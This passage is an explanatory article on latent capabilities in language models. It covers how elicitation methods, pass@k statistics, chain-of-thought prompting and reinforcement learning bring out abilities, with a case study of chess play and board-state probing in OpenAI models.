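# Latent AI capabilities: how they are elicited, observed and recognised

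## Latent, observed and recognised abilities, and the means of finding them

A latent capability is an ability that a trained AI model has but that no test or use has yet shown. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have such abilities because of how developers train them. Most of the training consists of predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. Developers don't program each ability separately, so they have no list of what the model can do and must find out by testing it. Testing misses some abilities, and *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) points to numerous cases in which people brought out an ability only after a model's release, sometimes long after.

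An ability becomes an observed capability once someone has seen the model show it under conditions they can state. It becomes a recognised capability when an institution, such as a developer or a regulator, acknowledges it in a statement, decision or rule. Programming in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, went quickly from latent to observed to recognised. OpenAI had not explicitly trained GPT-3 to write programs, and the ability was latent until someone asked for one. The company's researchers observed it when they gave the model short descriptions of Python functions and got simple programs back. OpenAI then recognised the ability by publishing the finding and acting on it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how the finding led the company to build Codex, a specialised coding model whose descendants power the programming assistant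 GitHub Copilot.

This order does not always hold. An institution may act on an ability before anyone has shown it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for tools to test whether models could help produce nuclear or biological threats. At the time, forecasters still expected some dangerous abilities to emerge only in the years ahead, but waiting for a demonstration of such abilities would be risky. An institution may also accept that a model has an ability it lacks, for instance because a test gives credit for lucky guesses.

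### One model, many scores

The software around a model can affect its score considerably. A harness, also called a scaffold, is a program that gives a model tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop so it can work on a task over many steps. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in several harnesses on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or answering a question with the help of the web. In each run on a task, the model could read and write at most 500,000 tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words.

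GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks after pretraining alone, and 30% in the same basic harness after OpenAI trained it further. Adding better tools and a second model that chose the most promising of eight possible actions at each step raised this to 38%, though METR could not distinguish that gain from chance. Two open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. METR says it spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so the 5% figure is probably too low.

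GPT-4 has no single score here, because each score depends on the method and budget used as well as the model. If the successes are real, a score is a lower bound on ability, since a model that fails a task with one method and budget might succeed with another. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish test results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions, so that others can see what nobody tried.

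Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point by defining two terms. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability itself. If the task is translating French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Under these definitions, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a working prompt that nobody has found.

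Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a trained model can give, and the elicitation gap measures what that effort adds. Write S(m) for the model's score with method m, and m₀ for the plain test, usually one short question and one answer. For a budget B, the gap is

G(B) = max S(m) − S(m₀), with the maximum taken over all methods m that cost no more than B.

The numbers in this example are invented:

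| Method | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain test | $0.10 | 20% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | $0.20 | 28% |
| Ten attempts with an automatic check | $1.00 | 41% |
| Badly built harness | $2.00 | 35% |
| Well-built harness | $4.00 | 55% |

A tester with $1 to spend on each task finds a gap of 21 points. At $2 the gap is still 21, because the badly built harness does worse than ten plain attempts and the formula uses the best score. At $4 the gap is 35. It cannot shrink as the budget grows, because the cheaper methods remain available. No tester tries every method, so a measured gap is also a lower bound.

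How large B should be depends on whom the testers represent. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats them as stand-ins for people who might misuse the model, so they need at least as much labour and skill as those people. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch any lone terrorist, but they do not outmatch the whole open-source community, which can keep improving a model once its weights (the numbers set during training) are public.

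Usage of the term "elicitation gap" varies a little. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, groups it with the "evals gap" described by the testing organisation Apollo Research, and credits METR with showing that differences in elicitation are much larger than differences between model versions. METR's March 2024 figures do not show this. OpenAI's further training added 26 points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and METR's own work added 8. The elicitation gap is distinct from capability overhang, the gap between what available AI systems can do and what people use them for.

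### The methods, from cheapest to dearest

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put a wide range of techniques on one scale by asking how much more computation in training would have bought the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase on the benchmark in question, and some more than a twentyfold one, a range that AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also gives. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from other research papers, so the individual figures are rough. In approximate order of cost, the main methods are these:

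1. Rewording the prompt. The tester asks the same question in another way, for example by spelling out the form of the answer or asking for a plan first. This costs little beyond the tester's time.
2. Worked examples in the prompt. The tester puts a few solved problems ahead of the new one, and the model continues the pattern. The model needs no training, but the longer prompt made each run between 5 and 50 times dearer in the cases that Davidson and colleagues examined.
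3. Repeated sampling. A model's output involves chance, so the tester runs it many times and keeps the best answer or the most common one.
4. More inference compute, which is the computation a model spends while working on a task. The tester lets the model write out long working before it answers, or raises the token budget.
5. Tools and a harness. The model gets a command line, a calculator or a web browser, and the harness feeds the results back to it until the task ends. One harness that searched over many possible solutions multiplied the cost of a coding test by about 80.
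6. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. It changes the model's weights, where the other methods change only what goes in and what happens to what comes out. The computation typically costs less than 1% of the original training.

How the methods rank by cost depends on how often the model will run. In one of the surveyed cases, training a checker and having it rate 100 candidate solutions multiplied the running cost by 200. Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator and a search engine cost about 0.1% as much as the original training, with no added cost afterwards. Sampling many solutions is therefore cheap for someone who wants to demonstrate an ability once, but it may be the most expensive method on the list for a company with millions of users.

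### Counting attempts with pass@k

Repeated sampling has its own statistic, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain no success. They then average the result over all the problems in the test.

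Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts. The estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 98/100, or 2%, at k = 1, and 1 − (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about 75%, at k = 50. Putting the 2% success rate straight into the textbook formula, 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰, gives 64%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and its estimates are too low on average.

Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100. Achieving the second figure in practice requires a way to tell which attempt is right, which automatic tests can provide for programs. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 77.5% when tests were used to select from 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the attempt with the highest average probability under the model was selected. A user who has no tests to run can expect a result closer to the lower figure.

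Guessing is a worse problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems that has only 30 different answers. A model reached a perfect score on it with 8,192 attempts per problem, but blind guessing among the 30 answers would score about 97% with just 100. One proposed remedy, CoT-Pass@k, has another model judge the written reasoning as well as the answer, but *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that this adds almost nothing on recent models. In the same audit, raising the token budget alone changed pass@64 by more than fifty points, so even with many attempts, a score is not well defined unless the tester also states how long each attempt may run.

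### Revealing an ability or teaching one

If a model fails a task but succeeds after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an ability or taught one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the score alone is not enough to tell which, because a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. The difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more information.

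Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful outputs more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before this training, called base models, with the trained versions. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more, leading by about 9 points at 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's working on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model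 got wrong before training and right after it. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports significant gains in mathematical reasoning from training on a single problem, which is unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics.

All this suggests that the training mostly made rare successes common, but training does not always work that way. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles based on an old browser game about sorting robots, using their own programming notation. On one family of these puzzles, a small model scored zero even with 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. They therefore gave partial credit at first, for each test case a program passed, and then switched to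 all-or-nothing rewards. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole family.

It would be odd to call that ability latent. A sceptic could still reply that 128 attempts is not very many, and that a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including correct programs. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, accept that almost any output is possible and conclude that mathematical possibility is the wrong test. They ask what a model can practically produce within finite budgets, and call this its accessible support. They define elicitation as training that makes behaviour within the support more likely, and creation as training that extends the support. The limits of the support depend on the base model, the sampling method,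 the evaluation signal and the compute budget. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the debate over teaching and eliciting as unresolved, and it will probably remain so if treated as a yes-or-no question.

Whether an ability is latent becomes a tractable question once we specify how much extra training is allowed. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) count the bits in the shortest program that gets a given model to a score δ on a task, including any data or weights the program contains. If b bits are enough, the model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the measured lengths are upper bounds, and they know of no principled cut-off for b. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, were enough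 for strong performance on some tasks. But models straight from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. The developers' later training cut that size by several orders of magnitude. The same ability can therefore be latent in a pretrained model if the allowance is a gigabyte, but not if it is a hundred kilobytes.

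Donoway and colleagues measure from the side of the training data. Their excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L

where ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on training example i just before it learns from that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average error on new ones. With errors expressed in bits, the result is the amount of usable information that the model absorbed. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts adjustable weights instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones closed up to half of the distance between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and thousands to tens of thousands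 closed 95% of it.

An ability is latent relative to a stated amount of extra training. GPT-3's ability to write simple programs from a prompt counts as latent even when no extra training is allowed. That discovery led to Codex, which OpenAI trained on 100 billion tokens, mostly of code. To the researchers' surprise, starting from an existing GPT model gave no better result than starting from scratch, though it made training faster. Codex's skill therefore seems to have come from the extra training on code.

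## Step-by-step reasoning: an ability found by changing the prompt

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, its paper on the model reported poor results on arithmetic such as multiplication. Within weeks, some users found that GPT-3 could do sums it otherwise got wrong if they staged a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem one step at a time. They used GPT-3 through OpenAI's test interface for developers or through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the writer Gwern Branwen, dates the discovery to July 2020.

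Branwen wrote that account later, but a forum post from the early days of GPT-3, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, records one such attempt. Its author used AI Dungeon to ask GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers and, with some prompting, got a two-step procedure. The author then ran two copies of the model, one to take the first number from the list and the other to keep a running total. This worked for small numbers, but the model struggled with large ones, and the author had to rerun two steps that produced no answer.

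It is hard to tell how much of this was GPT-3's doing. One commenter expected people to share the demonstrations in which the human's contribution was hardest to see, but thought this affected the example only slightly. Another reader pasted in the same opening question and got a muddled reply. So users had observed the ability in 2020, but not under conditions that others could easily repeat. One user's post about writing fiction with the model, *GPT-3* (2020), rightly points out that a failed test shows only that the prompt didn't work.

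Researchers later found the same technique, apparently more than once. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes "scratchpads", a method from Nye and colleagues that had models write out intermediate results, mainly when working with programs. AI Dungeon's players got credit later. A comment under the forum post links to an article about the episode that The Atlantic published in April 2026.

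### Eight examples, then five words

The method got its lasting name in January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked solutions into the prompt. One of their test problems concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first shows the model a solved problem about tennis balls, in one of two forms:

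- If the solved problem gives only its answer, 11, the model replies that the cafeteria has 27 apples.
- If the solved problem also shows how to get to 11, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and gives 9 as the answer.

With eight such examples, the score of PaLM, then Google's largest language model, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. That was slightly better than a version of GPT-3 that had been fine-tuned on such problems and used a second model to check its answers. The researchers also read 50 of the solutions in which another Google model, LaMDA, had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but two.

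Only models with around 100 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or more benefited from writing out steps. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The steps also helped little or not at all on problems that needed only one operation.

Wei and colleagues took it for granted that the model needed examples, and didn't report what it could do without any. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples a few months later and put five words after the question: "Let's think step by step." Once the model had written its working, they sent the whole text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to collect the result. They tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems:

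| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

A five-word instruction with no examples did far better than eight examples that didn't show their working, so most of the gain came from having the model write out the steps. The same words raised PaLM's accuracy from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. PaLM had no instruction training of the kind OpenAI used, so the effect doesn't depend on that training.

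The apparent gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, came from a badly worded baseline. Adding "Let's think step by step" seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but when Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase that asked for the answer, the model scored 54.3% without writing any reasoning. On MultiArith, the gain remained after the same change, with accuracy of 22.7% without the added words and 79.3% with them. On another commonsense test, the written steps made the score slightly worse.

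The exact wording mattered too, and there was little theory to explain why. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automated search for a better phrase. The search found a longer sentence, ending "to be sure we have the right answer", which raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5% on MultiArith. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, by a group at MIT, describes designing such prompts as more like art than science.

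### Why written steps help

A model like GPT-3 does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces, because it passes its input through the same stack of layers whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard sum. If it answers the apple problem at once, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition in a single pass. If it writes out its working, one pass has to produce only the 3, which then becomes part of the input, and a later pass can add 6 to it. With c units of computation per token, T tokens of working raise the total from about c to about (T + 1)c, and the written text serves as a memory between passes.

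The memory seems to be the important part. Wei and colleagues tried a prompt that made the model print a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. The dots gave the model the extra passes but couldn't record intermediate results, such as three apples being left, and it did about as well as it did without them. The researchers also had the model explain itself after answering, to test whether explanations help merely by prompting it to draw on relevant knowledge. That didn't improve its performance either.

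Breaking a problem into steps helps only if each step is reliable. If a model gets each step right with probability P, and any error makes the final answer wrong, it solves a problem of n steps with probability Pⁿ. *NN Inner Monologue* gives a five-step example, in which the model succeeds about 59% of the time at 90% accuracy per step and about 95% of the time at 99%. This would help explain why Wei and colleagues saw no gain in small models, whose individual steps were too often wrong.

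Branwen guesses that GPT-3 didn't write out its working by default because people seldom do so in the text models learn from. A model that predicts typical text will tend to give an answer straight after a question, even when it can't compute the answer in one pass. If that is right, the ability was latent because few contexts in the training data called for it, and a prompt could provide such a context.

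### Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or surfaces it

The scores from 2022 are now of historical interest, because users no longer need to ask for the steps. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote out its working at length by default. Yue and colleagues attribute the advance made by o1 and similar models chiefly to large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Such models have since gone far beyond school arithmetic. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

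If five words could bring out so much reasoning, the training may have added less than it seems. Yue and colleagues argue that it added no new reasoning. Their main evidence is that base models overtake their trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, once k is large. They found this in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and in mathematics, coding and picture problems. In one comparison the trained model began nearly 30 points ahead and still lost its lead. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

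Yue and colleagues provide a useful control for whether pass@k at large k can detect new reasoning. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k does rise when training brings in something from outside the base model.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They found that the trained model's solutions were highly probable under the base model and concluded that the base model could already have written them. This part of the analysis used 16 solutions from each model for just two problems.

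### Reasoning by sampling alone

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without further training. A language model assigns each possible text x a probability p(x), and ordinary sampling draws texts with that probability. Karan and Du instead draw them in proportion to p(x)^α, with α greater than 1, which makes likely texts even more likely. If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely texts more likely, sampling this way should have much the same effect.

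Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, a common setting that makes each next token more predictable. In a variation on their example, α = 2 and a problem has two possible first steps. Step A leads to one full solution, with probability 0.44, and step B leads to two, with probability 0.28 each. Low temperature squares the total for each first step, giving 0.44² ≈ 0.19 for A and 0.56² ≈ 0.31 for B, so B is likelier. Karan and Du's method squares each full solution before adding, giving 0.19 for A and 2 × 0.28² ≈ 0.16 for B, so A is likelier. They argue that this suits reasoning, where a step can look good on average but lead only to improbable continuations.

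Nobody can add up these quantities over all possible texts, so the method works by revision. The model writes a stretch of text. The program picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It keeps the new version x′ in place of the old x with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the chance that a rewrite of x yields x′. After a number of such revisions, the model extends the text and the process starts again. The program needs no answer key, only the model's own probabilities, but it pays for this with many rewrites. Karan and Du report that base models sampled in this way nearly match reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and in some cases beat it on tests outside mathematics, such as HumanEval, a coding test.

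The method has done less well on other models and harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to two Qwen3 models and a small Llama model. On MATH-500 it added 2.4 to 3.5 points, but reinforcement learning still scored roughly 10 to 11 points higher. On AIME, a much harder mathematics contest for school students, it gave the Qwen3 models no consistent gain. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may have lowered its AIME scores, since the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Even so, the original result looks like evidence about easier problems, where the base model is often already close to the answer.

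### Where the trained model differs

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where training makes a difference. They had a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right on 10.0% of attempts, the trained model on 19.3%, and the combination on 18.4%. The substitutions recovered about nine-tenths of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

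The trained model supplied all of those tokens, and an early token can redirect everything that follows, so we can't infer that the base model had nine-tenths of the ability all along. The combined solutions were also almost twice as long as the base model's own.

In a simpler version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright", the word the trained model nearly always opened with, and then let it continue on its own. It was right on 13.2% of attempts, which recovers about a third of the gain. This repeats Kojima and colleagues' experiment on harder problems and with one word instead of five, although finding the word required a trained model. The rest of the gain was harder to imitate. The trained model also wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution, against 0.3 times for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce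 the benefit of its later choices.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that some of the base models' successes at large k are luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23% of the time. Luck should also favour the base models, because their answers vary more and so cover more possibilities.

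Yue and colleagues' checks partly answer this. Besides solutions to school-level problems, they read solutions to the AIME problems that each model rarely got right. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found a sound derivation from the base model for five problems out of six, and from the trained model for four out of six. These samples are tiny. The coding results are better evidence, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the base models caught up in coding too. Guessing probably inflates the base models' lead in mathematics, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

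The length of training is a more serious problem for their conclusion. They leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would make a model more capable than its base model. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, argues that after prolonged training a model can solve problems its base model fails however many attempts it gets. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives some support to both sides. Short training mostly taught a model to put its answers in the expected format, which neither adds new reasoning nor reveals hidden reasoning. When the researchers restarted from the point where progress seemed to have stopped and trained for 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they judge to be a modest but real gain in reasoning. They did not test whether the base model could match that gain with more attempts.

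The same work shows that some of these abilities are easy to elicit. When the base model always chose its most likely next token, it failed the 29 problems that training later appeared to fix. With ordinary random sampling, 23.5% of its single attempts at these problems succeeded and 60% of sets of four attempts included a correct solution, so reinforcement learning had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce.

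Problems that a model never solves give the usual training nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that these are the problems that most call for new reasoning. Yue and colleagues' result may therefore reflect how developers usually set up the training more than what reinforcement learning can do. One proposed solution is a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that the model keeps meeting some it can just about solve. Another is partial credit, which worked on Sun and colleagues' robot puzzles.

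The two sides are also closer than they sound. Each round of reinforcement learning may only make a rare success common. But once a method that worked once in a thousand attempts works most of the time, the model can find solutions that build on it, and the next round can reinforce those. Over a long enough run, surfacing existing abilities could add up to creating new ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* takes the compatible view that training sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. For the small models and short runs that most of these experiments used, the evidence favours surfacing. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models, because their developers train them for much longer and outsiders can rarely sample from the base versions.

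Some developers now count a base model's rare successes when they measure its abilities. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, gives pass@k scores over many attempts because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary considerably between attempts. The model's developers found that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raised scores on MATH-500. For harder problems they leave the examples out, because the model may copy their length and stop reasoning too soon.

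## Chess in a text-completion model: an ability found by users

For much of 2023, people joked about chatbots' chess because ChatGPT would agree to a game and then make illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post, argued that the jokes were unfair because, with the right prompt, ChatGPT played at an Elo rating of about 1000, roughly the level of a casual player. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 76% for a gap of 200 points.

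The post's author later added a note saying that the post understated the ability. On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text, whereas the models behind ChatGPT had further training for conversation. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that the new model played at a rating of around 1800, the level of a good club player. It beat Stockfish, a free chess program with adjustable strength, at a setting rated about 1700.

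Slatton had concluded that GPT models couldn't play chess. GPT-4 had lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead, even when the prompt described the board and let it reason step by step. Another user replied that these additions were a mistake and that the prompt should stay close to a pure list of moves.

### A prompt that looks like a game record

The working prompt imitates Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard way of recording a chess game as text. This is a cut-down version of the one that Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, used:

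```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4 e5 2.
```

The most likely continuation of this text is White's second move. A small program takes that move, adds the opponent's reply and sends the longer record back to the model. The prompt doesn't include the positions of the pieces, so the model has to infer them from the moves, along with details such as whether a king can still castle.

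Small changes in format can cause errors. The model reads text in tokens that usually include the space before a word, so a prompt should not end with a space. Carlini followed this rule, but when a colleague castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O, the model continued with "-O" and turned the move into O-O-O, castling queenside. Carlini fixed this by adding a space in that one case.

The famous names in the header seem to matter less. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) replaced the header with one for a different tournament, and the model's rating was 1752, compared with 1742 with the original. But both headers described very strong players, so the comparison can't show how a header for two beginners would have affected the rating.

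Users got better arithmetic from GPT-3 by having it write more. For chess, however, a bare list of moves worked better than explanation, probably because games appear in that form in training text.

### How well the models played

Acher spent $100 on 878 games with four OpenAI models, mostly against Stockfish at strengths between about 1300 and 2000. The table covers the games against Stockfish, and any game with an illegal move counts as a loss.

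| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Text completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | None calculated |
| text-davinci-003 | Text completion | 52 | 98% | None calculated |

Acher estimates the overall rating of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1750, give or take 50, which would put it in the top 15% of fast-game players on the chess site Lichess. The estimate gives more weight to games played at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At a temperature of 0.8, the rating fell by more than 200 points. Users of the ChatGPT website couldn't change the temperature, so this alone might have made a model look weaker in a casual test there.

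Only 0.3% of the model's 23,066 moves were illegal, but games averaged about 50 moves, so 16% of them were affected. In 49 of the 70 affected games, the illegal "move" was "1-0", the notation for a win by White, and the model was playing Black in all but one of those. Stockfish's evaluations showed White clearly winning in nearly all of these positions. The model may have been resigning, but the prompt's header already gave the result as a win for White, which makes "1-0" a natural way to end the text. Excluding these endings, unfinished comments and pawn promotions that failed to name the new piece, 1.4% of games contained an illegal move. This helps to reconcile Acher's results with those of Carlini, who saw no illegal moves in a few thousand.

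Memorised games can't explain this. Acher began 73 games with ten random moves, which soon lead to positions nobody would reach in normal play, and the model made an illegal move in only two of the games. Carlini tested it on puzzles from real Lichess games, giving it the full record of each game up to the puzzle. It solved one rated 2600 but missed some trivial ones.

### Chess in the training data, or chat training in the way

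One explanation for the difference between the models is that training for conversation damages the ability. Acher's conclusion that the games were the first solid evidence of this is too strong, because the models differ in other ways, OpenAI hadn't disclosed what chess data either was trained on, and the chat models received the game as a series of messages instead of a PGN record. Text-davinci-003 is also a completion model and could hardly finish a game, so being a completion model is not enough to produce the ability.

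The other explanation is the training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI published in December 2023, mentions in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. The appendix doesn't cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it seems likely that OpenAI trained it on similar data.

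In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played surprisingly well, while the others played poorly. Rauno wrote in a forum summary that Dynomight found a much smaller gap between the base and chat versions of other companies' models. If chat training alone explained the poor play, those base versions should have played well too.

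A week later Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison reports that two changes helped most. One was putting three worked examples in the prompt, each with a valid position and the expected answer, and the other was having the model repeat the whole game so far before giving its next move. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

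Repeating the game may help because it turns a chat back into text completion. When GPT-4o chooses a move, the text immediately before it is a game record, much like those in its pretraining data. Nobody has shown that this is why repetition helps, but it fits with the success of the bare PGN prompt.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. Training on many good games would have given OpenAI's models the ability, and the chat format then made it hard to elicit. GPT-4 is the clearest case, since its training data included strong players' games and it still played at about 1300 in Acher's tests. Dynomight's result can't show whether chat training also did some permanent damage, because GPT-4o is a different model and outsiders have no base version of it to test.

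### A model's estimate of the players' skill

Carlini noticed that the model did not play to win. When a game began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move, the model answered with the same terrible move. People who play the Bongcloud are seldom serious, and their opponents often copy it.

Carlini then tested this more systematically by giving the model identical positions, reached either by the real moves or by a legal but absurd sequence. It did only about half as well with the absurd sequences. Perhaps it predicted beginners' moves because the earlier moves resembled a beginners' game, or perhaps it tracked the pieces less accurately when the moves were strange.

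Outsiders can't examine the inside of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, built small models to study instead. Karvonen trained them to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, without giving them the rules. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, rated about 1300.

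To find out what the model represented, Karvonen used linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each square of the board, the probe calculates

P = softmax(A·W)

where A is a list of 512 activations, W is a table of weights that the probe learns, and P gives the probabilities of the 13 things that can be on a square: nothing, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The probes were right about 99.6% of squares. On a model with random weights they managed 74.7%, so most of the remaining information came from training.

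A probe might still pick up information that the model never uses. Karvonen therefore deleted a piece from the model's activations, leaving the written game unchanged, and checked whether the model's next moves were legal on the altered board. The moves were legal 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the edit. The model was evidently using its internal board to choose moves, which contradicts the view, repeated by Hackaday, that a language model has no concept of the board's state.

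Another probe could tell games between players rated above 2050 from those between players rated below 1550 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for random weights. An estimate of skill is useful for predicting the next move, since weak players make different moves from strong ones. To change the estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 high-skill games, subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games, and added a multiple of the difference, v, to the activations x while the model played:

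x′ = x + αv

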